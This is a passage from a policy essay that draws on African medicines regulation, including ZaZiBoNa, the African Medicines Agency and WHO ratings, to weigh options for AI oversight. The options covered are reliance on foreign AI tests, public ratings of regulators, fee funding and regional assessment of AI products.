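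Zimbabwe's experience suggests that a regulator can learn from helping its neighbours. Its agency lent ZaZiBoNa the three people who coordinate the scheme's assessments, its inspections and the wider regional project. All 20 of its assessors took part. From 2020 to 2023 it also worked with Namibia, Eswatini and South Africa on a project to improve safety monitoring of medicines, according to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*. But the agency has also had a lot of outside help, so it is impossible to say how much of its rating comes from the joint work.

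### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union created the African Medicines Agency by treaty in 2019 to coordinate medicines regulation across the continent. The agency began operating in October 2025 and is based in Kigali, Rwanda. On 26 October 2026 it inaugurated seven expert committees, on subjects such as vaccines, clinical trials and medical devices. That week it also launched one hub to train regulators and another to help researchers and manufacturers understand what evidence regulators want, according to the African Medicines Agency (2026).

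The African Medicines Agency's committees will assess evidence, inspect factories and advise national regulators, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). The agency doesn't approve medicines for sale, so a manufacturer that wants to sell across Africa will still need up to 55 national decisions, though the agency might save it from answering the same scientific questions many times. Like ZaZiBoNa, the agency can agree on a recommendation but can't make countries act on it promptly.

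The African Medicines Agency's finances are also uncertain. GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* reports that the agency's supporters were still trying to get more countries to ratify the treaty and to find lasting funding. The agency does not appear to have published its budget or staff numbers. It is too new to show whether a continental body can raise capacity faster than regional schemes, and the training hub had been open for only about a month by the end of November.

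### Relying on someone else's AI test

Medicines regulators already rely on trusted outside assessments. WHO, for example, assesses some medicines, and a southern African country that relies on this work can register one within 90 days of completing its checks. An AI regulator with three engineers could save even more time by using a British or Singaporean test.

But the regulator would have to make sure that the test covered the model its own citizens use. A developer can change the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing its name. Medicines change too, but regulators normally know about a new ingredient or factory and have procedures for approving it. If anyone can download the model, an engineer can compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that they are identical. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator needs the developer to identify the version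 and report changes.

The lack of agreed test standards for AI is a bigger obstacle. Most ZaZiBoNa products are generics, so assessors mainly check the quality of the copy and whether the body absorbs it like the original. Their reports follow common templates and international guidelines. In 2020 the scheme still lacked templates for new drugs, and a frontier model is more like a new drug than a generic. Reliance would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a lender's chatbot states repayment terms correctly.

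Confidentiality is easier to solve in principle. ZaZiBoNa asks a medicine company for written consent before its regulators assess a product together, and an AI institute could likewise ask a developer for permission to share a report with named regulators. The medicine company agrees because it wants to enter those regulators' markets, so an AI developer that can already sell there has less reason to consent.

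Reliance is therefore worth adopting now for downloadable models and for products whose suppliers agree to report changes, but it is a poor basis for approving the latest chatbot from a company that shares neither the chatbot's version history nor its test results.

### Rating AI regulators in public

A public rating of AI regulators would not need developers' cooperation. It could be based on whether a regulator has repeated a published test, handled a complaint from start to finish or obtained records from a company. WHO's requirement of consistent practice would be especially useful, because a government could not get full marks just for announcing an institute. Under the rule that the weakest function sets the overall level, a country also could not make up for a lack of engineers with a well-written strategy.

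It is less clear who would rate AI regulators. WHO had a mandate from its member states and decades of guidelines, and no international body has the same standing in AI. If experts can't agree on what a good evaluation looks like, they will struggle to judge whether a regulator can carry one out. An early scale should therefore focus on things that are easy to verify, such as whether a regulator has technical staff, money and legal powers, and whether it has completed any cases.

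Governments might also care less about an AI rating. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, hopes that reaching level 3 will help the country become a medicines exporter. A better AI regulator offers no similar benefit to a country that imports nearly all its AI models. Donors could link part of their funding to progress, but this could encourage regulators to collect paperwork for the assessors. Ratings are still worth copying if they start small and require evidence of real work.

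### Paying for AI oversight with fees

Fees are harder to transfer to AI regulation. A medicines regulator can charge for an application because a company normally can't legally sell an unregistered medicine. Most AI regulators have no equivalent power to keep a product off the market, so developers have no application to pay for. A chatbot also reaches users over the internet, without the importer or wholesaler that a medicine usually needs, and its developer may have no local office for a regulator to bill.

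The bank or clinic that uses the AI does have a local office and often a licence. A central bank could require lenders to pay for an assessment before using AI to make credit decisions. A team of 12 engineers would cost KSh144 million a year at the Kenyan costs assumed earlier. If each assessment took two people six weeks, the team could do 46 in a 46-week year. The fee for each assessment would have to be about KSh3.1 million, or $24,000, to cover the team's cost. A large bank could easily pay this, but a small start-up might not be able to.

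An annual levy on all licensed lenders would spread the cost and give the regulator income even in years with few applications. It would also reduce the regulator's temptation to approve products to please the lenders that pay its fees. Fee funding can work in regulated industries such as banking, but it won't pay for oversight of foreign general-purpose models unless a country first gains some power over their sale.

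### Assessing AI products regionally

Regional assessment would work best for a product that one company sells in several neighbouring countries. Suppose a lender uses the same AI system in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Kenya's central bank could write the first assessment, Tanzania's could review it, and all three could agree on one list of questions for the company. Each would then make its own decision under its own lending rules, whereas most participants in the national institutes' joint tests have no such decision to make.

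Eight of ZaZiBoNa's nine active members wanted a regional unit to receive applications, divide up the work and track progress. The central banks could start their scheme with such a unit. They could also publish how long each country takes to decide after a joint recommendation, which is the slow step, so that companies and governments could see the delays and complain about them.

They would also have to decide who does the assessments. In 2022, Sithole and colleagues recommended separating training from real assessments, because some countries had sent inexperienced people. This should improve the reports, but beginners would lose the practice that makes the scheme valuable to weak regulators. Pairing each beginner with an experienced assessor would keep some of that benefit but slow the work.

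Regional assessment is promising for local products, but it would not let three small countries make a foreign developer hand over an unreleased model. It also needs at least two regulators whose staff can already do assessments. A version of ZaZiBoNa for animal medicines stalled because its members had too few assessors and no money to bring them together, according to *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa*. The scheme has since resumed.
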